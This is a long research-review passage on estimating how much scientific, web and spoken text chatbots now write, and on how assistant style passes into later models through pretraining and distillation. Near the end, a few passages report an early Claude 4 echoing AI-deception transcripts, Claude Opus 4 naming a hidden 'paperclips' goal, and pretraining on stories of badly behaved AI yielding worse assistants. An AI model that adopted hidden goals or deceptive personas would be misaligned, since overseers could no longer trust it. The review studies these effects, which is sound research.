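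The researchers built two sets of words with no overlap. The first, 291 style words that each appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts, had a gap of 13.6 points. The second, ten common words (across, additionally, comprehensive, crucial, enhancing, exhibited, insights, notably, particularly and within), had a gap of 13.4 points. The researchers report the average, 13.5%, as the minimum for 2024, which corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year. The same calculation with four Covid words in 2021 gave 6.9 points.

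The researchers picked both sets to make the gap as large as possible, which could inflate the result in a small sample but hardly matters with over a million abstracts a year. The close agreement between the sets is reassuring because they are open to different errors. Writers are more likely to notice and delete a rare, showy word than a common one like "within", but common words are more likely to have been rising in use for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

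The minimum share of papers written with chatbot help varied widely between groups, from about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, 25% for the journal *Sensors*, and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suggest two explanations. Researchers who write in a second language may use chatbots more, or native speakers may use them just as often but be better at removing the words that sound wrong. If the second is right, the true share for every group is closer to the high figures. The researchers lean towards this explanation and suggest that overall use was above 30%.

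### The mixture estimate

A minimum leaves open how large the true share is. Estimating it directly requires some knowledge of how often chatbots use each word. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treat a body of papers as a mixture of sentences that people wrote and sentences that a chatbot substantially modified. For any word,

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × model rate

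where α is the share of modified sentences. Solving for α gives

α = (observed rate − human rate) / (model rate − human rate)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a word appears in 0.1% of the sentences that people write and 5% of those that a chatbot writes. If it appears in 1.08% of the sentences in this year's papers, then α, the share of sentences written by the chatbot, is (1.08 − 0.1) / (5 − 0.1), or 20%. This matches the observed rate, since 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%.

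Liang and colleagues estimate α from many words at once, choosing the single value that best fits them all. They took the human rates from papers written before ChatGPT and the model rates from text they generated with a language model. They count a sentence as modified only if the chatbot did more than correct its spelling and grammar, for instance by summarising existing text or writing prose from an outline. To test the method, they mixed known amounts of model text, from 0% to 25%, into papers from 2022 that predated ChatGPT. The estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true amounts.

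They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals and from arXiv and bioRxiv, two preprint servers where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, and bioRxiv covers biology. The table gives α in per cent for four groups.

| Field | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
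|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4 | 22.5 | 19.6 |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Mathematics | 2.5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| *Nature* and sister journals | 3.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the first column is almost entirely error, because the method was detecting chatbot text when there was almost none. After subtracting that error, about 20% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 5% in mathematics abstracts were chatbot-modified.

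Chatbot use was also higher among authors who posted more preprints and in papers that closely resembled another paper. In computer science, α was 23.0% for the half of abstracts most similar in content to another paper and 18.7% for the other half. Crowded fields may push people to write faster, or chatbots may make papers sound alike. Liang and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Papers with high and low chatbot use were about equally similar to papers from 2022, but the difference in similarity widened when the team compared them with other papers from 2023.

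*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) makes a later estimate of the same kind for computer science papers from 2023 to 2025. It puts α at 21.4% for review papers, which survey other people's work, and at 14.0% for the rest. Pangram, a program that classifies individual texts as human or machine-written, gave 20.0% and 11.4% for the same groups. The two methods agree fairly well, but their figures are averages over three years of rising use, so they understate the level at the end of the period.

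### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates for biomedical papers in 2024 range from 13.5% to 52%. Most of the spread comes from arithmetic and from what each study counts. In the notation of the excess-word method, with m for the share of chatbot-processed abstracts that contain a given word, the mixture equation becomes

p − q = α · (m − q)

Since m cannot exceed 1, the factor in brackets is always below 1 and usually far below it. The gap p − q is therefore always smaller than α. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use this to improve on the earlier method, which two of them had helped to devise. Setting m to its largest possible value gives a higher minimum:

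α ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in the researchers' sample contained the word "these", compared with the 33% predicted from earlier years. The new formula divides this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts that were expected not to contain the word, which gives a minimum of 25% for the share of abstracts that had been through a chatbot. The researchers then widened the set of words until almost any text that had been through a chatbot should contain at least one of them, which brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

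A later analysis used the earlier study's 379 style words to estimate chatbot use in 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. It estimated that chatbots were used in 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers from 2024, rising to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. The 31% estimate is consistent with the earlier minimum of 13.5% for 2024, although the newer sample includes only open-access papers.

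The 89% figure is less certain than the simulations suggest. The set of words is so wide that a very high share of papers would be expected to contain one even without chatbots, and a small error in that expected share changes the estimate a lot. If 98% of papers contain a word from the set and the trend predicts 92%, the estimate is 75%, but it falls to 67% if the right prediction was 94%. Such errors matter because it is hard to predict human vocabulary three years ahead. Surveys offer some independent support for a high figure. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used chatbots to help with writing.

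The 89% figure also counts any paper with a trace of chatbot text. Holzwarth and colleagues sampled 255-word passages and estimated that chatbots had been used on 68% of those from Discussion sections in December 2025, and on 32% of those from Methods sections. A later model trained on these papers would therefore learn from much less chatbot prose than 89% implies, and most of it would come from passages where authors interpret their results.

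Liang's mixture estimate has a different weakness. It depends on the model rate, so researchers have to guess which chatbot authors used and what they asked it to do. If the invented word above appeared in 2.5% of chatbot sentences instead of 5%, the same papers would give α = 0.98 / 2.4, or 41%. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a real case in which two teams examined computer science abstracts from early 2024, each using text from its own prompts. Liang's team estimated 18%, while Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated 35% in a 2024 paper.

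### Why "delve" became rare again

The model rate also helps explain why "delve", the best-known marker word, has almost disappeared again. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024, and words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April. "Significant" and "additionally", which chatbots also favour, kept rising.

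Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, followed the words for two more years, using the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They took 17 marker words that Comas-Forgas and colleagues had identified in abstracts. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022, while five ordinary connectives stayed level or declined. By 2026, only 6 of the 17 were more than twice as common. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years.

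Authors who study chatbots also quote them, which could have produced the rise in these words. Kosch and colleagues therefore separated the papers that mentioned language models in the abstract or introduction from the rest. In 2024 "delve" occurred 0.76 times per 10,000 words in the papers that mentioned them and 0.59 times in the others, so quotation explains little of the rise. Two of the 17 words were absent from the field. "Tapestry" peaked only once, in 1995, when CHI authors were writing about a software system of that name.

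The same split between words appears in Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, which covers almost 640,000 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. "Delve" and "insight" rose and then declined, but "across" kept rising in all four fields studied. "Underscore" accelerated more than any other verb in medical preprints, but its trend did not change significantly in artificial intelligence, statistics or quantitative biology. A list of marker words drawn from one field can therefore be unreliable in another.

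The fall has three possible explanations: authors remove the words, newer models no longer write them, or authors use chatbots less. Geng and Trotta favour the first. Papers that named "delve", "intricate" and other words as signs of ChatGPT appeared in March and April 2024, and the fall began at once. Leiter and colleagues had attributed it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not release that model until May. Geng and Trotta also had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model of the same family, revise real abstracts, and words such as "intricate" became more frequent. When the prompt told the model to avoid four of the words, they became less frequent but did not vanish, so authors could have caused much of the fall by adding a single line to their prompts.

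Kosch and colleagues prefer the second explanation, that the models changed. They argue that authors avoiding suspicious words would have dropped all of them, whereas CHI authors dropped only some. This argument is weak, because authors would avoid only the words they had heard about. "Underscore" is better evidence for their view, because its use kept rising even though researchers had flagged it too. Developers do retrain models to drop notorious habits, as OpenAI did with the em dash. The two explanations may well apply to different periods. Authors' caution fits the sudden turn in April 2024, but the models had probably changed by 2026, when "delve" was back at its old level across one conference's 1,703 papers. Testing a series of models on the same editing task would settle the matter, but neither team did so.

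The third explanation fits the evidence badly. If researchers had merely used chatbots less, α would have fallen and the excess of every marker word would have shrunk in the same proportion. Instead, "delve" fell while "underscore" and "across" rose, as did "rather than" in language-technology papers. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates also rise continually from early 2023 to the end of 2025.

If the model rate falls, a word can become rarer while chatbot use grows. For example, if the invented word's rate in chatbot-modified sentences drops from 5% to 1% while α doubles from 20% to 40%, the observed rate becomes 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1%, or 0.46%, less than half of what it was. A researcher who assumed a model rate of 5% would conclude that α was about 7%. Once the model rate reaches the human rate, the word gives no information about α, and the formula divides by zero.

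Estimates of chatbot use based on marker words can be wrong if models' vocabulary has changed or if authors have edited the words out. New samples from current models would correct the first error but not the second, because laboratory samples do not reproduce the editing that determines how often the words appear in published text. Editing also distorts comparisons between countries, because fluent writers of English are better at spotting the words. It matters for later models too, because an author who deletes "delve" from a chatbot's paragraph and keeps the rest still publishes chatbot text, which a count of "delve" in a training corpus would miss. Geng and Trotta recommend counting common words, because authors are less likely to suspect them. Their examples include "significant", as well as "is" and "are", which chatbots use less than people do and which have been declining in abstracts.

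### Denser prose before chatbots

Counting common words again raises the problem that the use of some words was already changing, and the CHI papers show how serious this can be. Their average word length stayed within 0.2 characters of 5.2 from 1982 to 2020, then rose to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. Their Flesch reading-ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, dropped from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. Texts that score below 30 are considered very difficult.

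Kosch and colleagues estimated when the change began instead of assuming that it began with ChatGPT. They fitted one straight line to the years before a possible break and another to the years after it, tried each year as the break, and kept the one with the smallest errors. They repeated this on 400 random resamples of the papers. The break in the share of long words came in 2021 in 95% of the resamples, and the break in average word length came in 2022. Authors had submitted papers for the 2021 CHI conference in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Verbs that researchers take as signs of chatbot use followed the same pattern in CHI titles. Fewer than 4% of titles contained one until 2019, compared with 6.0% in 2021 and 11.4% in 2024.

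The rate of change increased once authors had chatbots. Word length, reading ease and most of the team's other measures changed more between the three conferences from 2024 to 2026 and the three before them than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Reading ease fell by 5.0 points between 2025 and 2026 alone, compared with 2.9 points from 1982 to 2020. The team concludes that chatbots sped up an existing trend.

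Other changes at the conference complicate this conclusion. CHI abolished its page limit in 2021, the same year as the break. Words lengthened equally in short and long papers, so paper length alone is not the cause, but the team could not rule out some other effect of the new format. The conference also nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2026 and took in many new authors. The 2026 figures come from a single edition, and the team treats them as provisional.

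The preprint study took the opposite approach and fixed the break in advance. For each feature of the prose, Hubarava and Ineichen fitted

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T

where t counts months from the start, I switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, and T counts the months since then. The coefficient β₁ is the old slope, and β₃ is the change in slope after ChatGPT. For syllables per word β₃ was positive in all four fields, and longer words explain most of the loss of readability. But a model with a fixed break will find a steeper slope after November 2022 even if the real turn came in 2021. The result is therefore compatible with the CHI finding, and Hubarava and Ineichen are careful not to attribute any of it to chatbots.

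If a word began to spread before chatbots did, this would affect the excess-word estimates to different degrees. For example, a common word might have appeared in 10% of papers from 2018 to 2020, 11% in 2021 and 12% in 2022, and its use might have kept rising by one percentage point a year without chatbots, reaching 14% in 2024. Kobak and colleagues extend the change between 2021 and 2022, so their method would predict 14%. Holzwarth and colleagues fit a line to all five years, which would predict 12.6% and count the other 1.4 points as chatbot use. The longer series makes their estimate less sensitive to one unusual year but more likely to miss a recent change in the trend.

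A 28-fold rise in "delves" within two years is too abrupt for such a trend, and nobody has proposed another cause that would explain its timing. The causal claim is weaker for "across", word length and density, where chatbots may have added to a change that people had already begun. Both groups admit that they cannot tell a chatbot's sentence from one by an author who picked up its vocabulary by reading. They expect reading to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing, but they did not measure it.

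## Assistant prose on the web, in speech and in pretrained models

Research papers are only a small part of the text a new model learns from in pretraining. The largest source is the public web, and most developers get their copy of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has published regular snapshots of web pages since 2008. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and gains 3 to 5 billion every month. It leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

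### How much of the web chatbots write

An estimated 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a chatbot had written or edited. For this estimate, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They took extra pages from heavily linked sites to have enough for a comparison, then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of what Common Crawl had saved.

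Detectors miss some chatbot text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag can be far from the true share. If f is the share of human pages that a detector flags by mistake, and s is the share of chatbot pages that it catches, the mixture formula used for research papers becomes

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The team measured f on snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. Their main detector was Open Pangram, a free model from the company that makes the Pangram classifier. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from those years and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

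The team measured s on text known to come from models. Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of the English texts that a model had written in full. If it flagged 27% of English-only pages, for example, the true share would be (27 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. The team's actual calculation also uses a second detector, Binoculars, which judges English text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models, and it lets the error rates differ between kinds of page.

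| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Share with chatbot text (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8 |
| English and another language | 20.2 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com sites | 29.5 |
| .org sites | 14.6 |
| .edu sites | 6.1 |
| .gov sites | 5.8 |
| Most heavily linked sites | 11.6 |
| Least linked sites | 27.5 |

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the machine-written texts in the one multilingual collection, which used texts from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the test collections cover. If the detector catches half of the chatbot text in those languages, the 17% estimate falls to about 12%, ignoring false positives. Two other errors lower the overall estimate. The team counts any machine text from before 2022 as a detector mistake, and the two detectors tend to miss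 the same pages.

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which few other sites link to, account for about four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021. The same paper cites an audit by Russell and colleagues, which found detectable chatbot text in about 9% of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Most of the articles with such text appeared in small local papers.

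### Old pages, new pages and short pages

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of chatbot authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram. The larger study used the same archive and detector, and the dates are a month apart, but its figures work out at about 28% for all pages with some English on them.

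Most of this gap could come from what each team counted. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for what it missed, and they describe no minimum page length. If they kept the short pages that Visokay and colleagues dropped, and those pages contained no detectable chatbot text, the 28% becomes 0.58 × 28%, or 16% of all pages. A detector that catches 72.5% of chatbot text would then flag about 12%. This estimate depends on a guess about the short pages and ignores the teams' different score thresholds for flagging a page.

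Pew Research Center, which published the smaller study, checked Open Pangram against Pangram's commercial version on 62,370 pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but high agreement is expected because most pages contain no chatbot text. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that false positives add little to the 10%.

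A snapshot also contains many pages that predate chatbots, so its overall share is a poor measure of what people publish now. Between 10% and 15% of the pages in the Pew sample carried a publication date. Among those in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of chatbot authorship. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found 35%, for English-language sites newly published in mid-2025. They sampled pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them and ran a commercial Pangram detector on each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words.

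The two figures match partly by luck, because one covers all pages with a date from December 2022 to July 2026 and the other covers new pages in a single period. Pew Research Center acknowledges that pages that carry a date are unusual. They are probably more often news items and blog posts than shop listings or contact pages.

New pages feed into the snapshots, which gives a way to check the estimates against each other. Let S be the share of chatbot pages in the crawl, n the share among new pages, and d the fraction of the crawl that new pages replace each year. Then

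yearly change in S = d × (n − S)

If n and d stay level, S rises more and more slowly because the gap between n and S shrinks. The marketing firm Graphite found that the chatbot share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. But Visokay and colleagues found that the growth of chatbot text in the whole crawl nearly doubled in speed over about the same period. Both findings can be right if articles aren't typical of the web. For instance, chatbot use may have kept rising on business sites, or owners may have used chatbots to rewrite existing pages. Neither study tests these possibilities.

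### What reaches a training corpus

Developers seldom train on the raw crawl. They filter it first, because it is full of duplicate pages, leftover page code, and material such as hate speech and pornography. Filtering can raise or lower the chatbot share. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the chatbot pages and a fraction h of the human ones, then

share after filtering = S × a / (S × a + (1 − S) × h)

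Suppose that S is 24%, as in the August 2026 snapshot. If a filter keeps 20% of chatbot pages and 10% of human pages, 39% of the pages in the resulting corpus contain chatbot text. If it instead keeps 10% of chatbot pages and 20% of human pages, the share is 14%. A quality filter that selects for complete sentences and tidy organisation could well favour chatbot pages, since chatbots are good at both. Removing duplicates might take out networks of sites that publish the same generated text, but it would do little about thousands of articles that a chatbot wrote separately and that sound alike. Developers can also try to filter out model-written text.

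The mix of sources matters as much. A developer who draws half of a corpus from snapshots made before 2022 and half from recent ones would have a share of about 12% before filtering. Preferring heavily linked sites also lowers the share, as does adding books and code. Pages vary in length, so the share of pages may differ from the share of words a model trains on. None of these web studies measured a corpus after filtering, so 24% is a reasonable but rough starting point for guessing the share in a new model's web data.

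### Marker words on web pages and in speech

Detectors give one figure per page, so they do not show which habits have spread. Bestvater and colleagues also counted some of these habits directly in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table shows uses per 10,000 words, averaged over each half-year.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
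|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Bestvater and colleagues compare the last column with the first and conclude that em dashes have doubled, the favoured words have more than doubled and the contrast construction has nearly tripled. The first column is a poor baseline because its averages rest on little text. Few pages in the early 2023 snapshots can have both carried a date and been newer than ChatGPT. Since the second half of 2023, the favoured words have risen by only about a fifth and the contrast construction by about a quarter, but em dashes have risen by a factor of 2.7. The list of favoured words also includes the common words "key", "significant" and "essential",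 which dilute any change in the rarer ones.

Dolezal and colleagues found no clear evidence that the spread of chatbot text is making writing styles on the web more alike, though 83% of the American adults they surveyed leaned towards agreeing that individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice. They turned each page's style into a list of numbers and measured how similar the pages from each month were. Similarity rose a little with the share of chatbot pages (a correlation of 0.24), but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With only 33 monthly samples, the test could also have missed a real effect. Chatbot pages did resemble each other in meaning 33% more than other pages did. Their average score for positive sentiment was also about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34), so some of the cheerful tone of chatbots has evidently reached the web.

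People may also pick up the words and use them without a chatbot's help. The studies of research papers could not separate this from pasted text, but it is easier to separate the two in speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, conversational podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They used synthetic control, a method from economics. For a word that ChatGPT favours, they combined the histories of other words into a comparison series that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release, and treated the gap that opened afterwards as the effect. The use of words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" rose abruptly above their comparison series.

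The comparison depends on the assumption that the other words would have kept pace. It also can't rule out that some speakers were reading aloud text a chatbot had drafted. That is more likely in a prepared lecture than in a conversation, so the podcasts are the more useful half of the data. If people do pick up these words by hearing or reading them, the assistant style can enter a training corpus through text that people wrote, which even a perfect filter against chatbot text would keep.

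### Testing what pretraining teaches

Chatbot text in a corpus could affect a base model in two ways. The model may learn to produce the assistant voice when a document calls for it, as it can produce a sonnet or a lease. Or its ordinary prose may drift towards that voice, so that it writes "underscore" in a travel blog. A good test would compare base models from before and after ChatGPT by prompting both with plain text, such as the first lines of a letter or a review. If a prompt included the special markers that developers use to separate the turns of a chat, those markers alone would make the newer model more likely to write like a chatbot.

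Base models have so far shown little sign of drift in their ordinary prose. Juzek and Ward's comparison used the base version of Llama 3.2, which was trained on data up to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The model almost never wrote "nuanced" until post-training, and Freeburg's Llama base model used fewer em dashes than human essayists. But chatbot text was still scarce in 2023. The estimate for .com pages was 7% by early 2024 and 29.5% in August 2026, so a base model trained on this year's web would be a much harder test.

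There is better, though informal, evidence that newer base models can write in the assistant voice. One person put chat markers around a question about making quick money and gave it to the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, which had no post-training. The model answered with five numbered headings in bold, each followed by bullet points, and ended with a reminder to watch out for scams. The person chose this answer from a handful of attempts, mainly to avoid odd formatting.

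Another experimenter left out the markers and began with a single sentence introducing a conversation between a human and Claude 5, GPT-5 or Grok 5. The base model's training data ended before any of these was available, so it had no transcripts of them to copy. It wrote 50 continuations for each name. Many were incoherent, but in the others the simulated assistants often sounded like the chatbots of 2024. They called a user's half-formed idea "absolutely fascinating", and one said that, as an AI language model, it had no feelings, a phrase familiar from ChatGPT. Some continuations drew on fiction instead, including one in which GPT-5 announced in 2017 that it was conscious and another in which Grok was a villain's henchman.

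These results show that the base model had picked up a good deal about how chatbots talk. They don't show how much of it came from chatbot answers and how much from people describing, quoting and mocking chatbots. The prompt named a chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence about the model's other prose. It also included no older base model for comparison. DeepSeek has not disclosed its corpus, though it has acknowledged that an earlier one contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

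A widely circulated argument among people who study these models holds that such findings are part of a larger pattern in which each generation of assistants helps define the character of the next, whether or not its developers want this. The developers of the first assistants asked base models to play a helpful AI of a kind that did not yet exist, and their examples gave little detail about its character, so the models had to fill in the rest. Base models now train on several years of chatbot answers and commentary about chatbots, and they can use these to fill the same gap. Anthropic saw a small instance of this effect in 2025, when an early version of Claude 4 sometimes produced text resembling transcripts that researchers had published from an experiment on AI deception.

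Critics reply that post-training shapes the assistant's character far more than a small number of web pages can. That is true of any behaviour the developer rewards or penalises, as the drop in em dashes from OpenAI's models showed. But post-training only rules out characters that give bad answers to its prompts. Many different characters would give good answers, and pretraining may determine which one the model ends up with. Small habits of phrasing that no rater objects to are among the traits most likely to carry over from pretraining.

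### Human roles as the source of the voice

The assistant voice might also come from people. Therapists, consultants and good teachers are patient, even-tempered and keen to help, and the web was full of their writing before chatbots existed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found some evidence for this inside the models.

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers, its activations, and researchers can treat each list as a point in space. Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They put the same 240 questions to every role, averaged the activations over the answers, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

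assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations during generation moves the model towards its usual character, and subtracting one moves it away. When the team subtracted a large enough multiple, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. So writing style and character are closely linked inside these models, at least at the extremes.

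The researchers then asked whether the axis exists before post-training. They computed it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it at varying strengths to the activations of the corresponding base models. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the team gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions for each opening at each strength. With the axis added, the base models more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, more often called the speaker friendly, kind or helpful, and less often mentioned spiritual or religious purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters, and that the model later learns, in post-training, to associate the character with being an AI.

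The dates weaken this conclusion. Meta gives December 2023 as the end of Llama 3.1's training data, and Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024. Both base models could therefore have been trained on chatbot text, and the experiment has no base model from before ChatGPT to compare them with. People also complete these openings far more often than chatbots do, so even a model with a clear representation of a chatbot might continue as a therapist. The axis came from the finished models, so adding it to a base model will bring out whatever the base model has that is closest to it, and a therapist may be only the nearest match.

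In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant just by placing fourteen example conversations before the user's question. A model can therefore play a polite, helpful assistant without having trained on ChatGPT's prose. Researchers have also found that some large base models tend to agree with the user before any preference training, although OpenAI's base models did not.

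The two accounts are compatible if they explain different features. Patience, agreement and a professional tone are common in human writing, so their presence in a base model is weak evidence of where they came from. But hardly anyone wrote "As an AI language model" before 2022, so a base model that produces the phrase from a plain prompt was almost certainly trained on chatbot text or on people quoting it. The same distinction between common and arbitrary habits helps show whether finished models, including those that call themselves ChatGPT, inherited a habit from another model or developed it independently.

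### What the persona selection model predicts

Marks and colleagues give the general theory behind both accounts. In their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a base model can simulate, which they call the Assistant. A finished chatbot should then behave like characters in its pretraining data, even where no one trained it to. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's taste for sugar by writing about "our ancestors", as a human author would. In another, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and it named the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded that goal.

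Earlier chatbots are among the characters that can be selected. Marks and colleagues write that information about these chatbots appears to influence the personas of current assistants, and that over several generations it may build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models keep using. This predicts that a change in web text by and about chatbots will shift the next chatbot's style before its developer begins post-training, but it doesn't predict how large the shift will be or which habits will carry over.

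The theory is hard to refute because when a chatbot does something that no person or fictional machine would do, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited ability to play the part. They acknowledge that they don't know how completely the theory accounts for a chatbot's behaviour, and that some internal features seem to appear only in post-training, although in one study these came to less than 1%. They also warn that researchers may notice features carried over from pretraining more readily because those are easier to interpret.

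Two experiments changed the training text itself, so they provide stronger evidence than prompting base models does. Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the number of passages describing well-behaved or badly behaved AI in a pretraining corpus, and the assistants they built from the resulting models behaved correspondingly better or worse. Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although none of the training examples had shown it doing so. An article complaining that chatbots say "delve" may therefore teach a model something about how chatbots talk, even if the article contains no chatbot prose.

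Neither experiment measured vocabulary or tone, so both support the route without showing that assistant style spreads through it. The Assistant Axis study also intervened, but on activations inside finished base models, and it did not establish which training pages had formed those activations. The other evidence, from the DeepSeek continuations, the paperclips and the early version of Claude 4, is observational, and the developers have not published those models' training corpora. A small laboratory could test whether style spreads this way by pretraining two modest models on the same corpus, but replacing the pages from after November 2022 in one copy with older pages on similar subjects. It would then give both models the same plain prompts and count the marker words.

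## Style passed on by training on another model's outputs

Fine-tuning experiments take much less computing than pretraining experiments, so researchers can choose which model's outputs to train on and compare how the resulting models write. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) fine-tuned a base model on 250,000 conversations in about five and a half hours on a single machine.

### How well a classifier can tell models apart

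To judge whether a student model writes like its teacher, researchers need a measure of how much two models' prose differs. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier's accuracy as the measure. The researchers collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3). They trained an existing text-analysis network on 10,000 answers from each model and had it identify which model wrote each of the remaining answers. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

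The researchers then stripped the answers down in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What remained of the answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

Word frequencies alone are enough to identify a model nearly nine times in ten, and the models differ in their use of common words as well as showy ones. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four models did. A far simpler classifier, which looked only at single words and pairs of words, reached 85.5%. The phrases it relied on most were often openings and transitions, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

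Sun and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers. New classifiers were still 91.4% accurate on paraphrased answers and 91.8% accurate on answers translated into Chinese, but only 58.1% accurate on one-paragraph summaries. A developer who paraphrases a rival's answers before training on them would lose the rival's exact phrases but probably keep much of what makes the answers recognisable, such as which points they include.

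For two models that supply equal numbers of texts, accuracy also has an exact meaning. The best possible classifier would reach

accuracy = ½ + D / 2

D = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts x, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models write x. D is 0 if the models write identically and 1 if they could never write the same text. A real classifier may miss some differences, so its accuracy gives only a minimum for D. An accuracy of 96.5% means that D is at least 0.93, and an accuracy of 59.8% means that it is at least 0.20.

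### Two training experiments

In their first training experiment, Sun and colleagues took the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had different pretraining data, and fine-tuned both on UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. The accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish the two models' answers fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

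The first experiment doesn't show what made the models alike, since any shared set of examples, even one written by people, might have had the same effect. The second experiment therefore used the same student model with two different teachers. The team had the post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma answer the UltraChat prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

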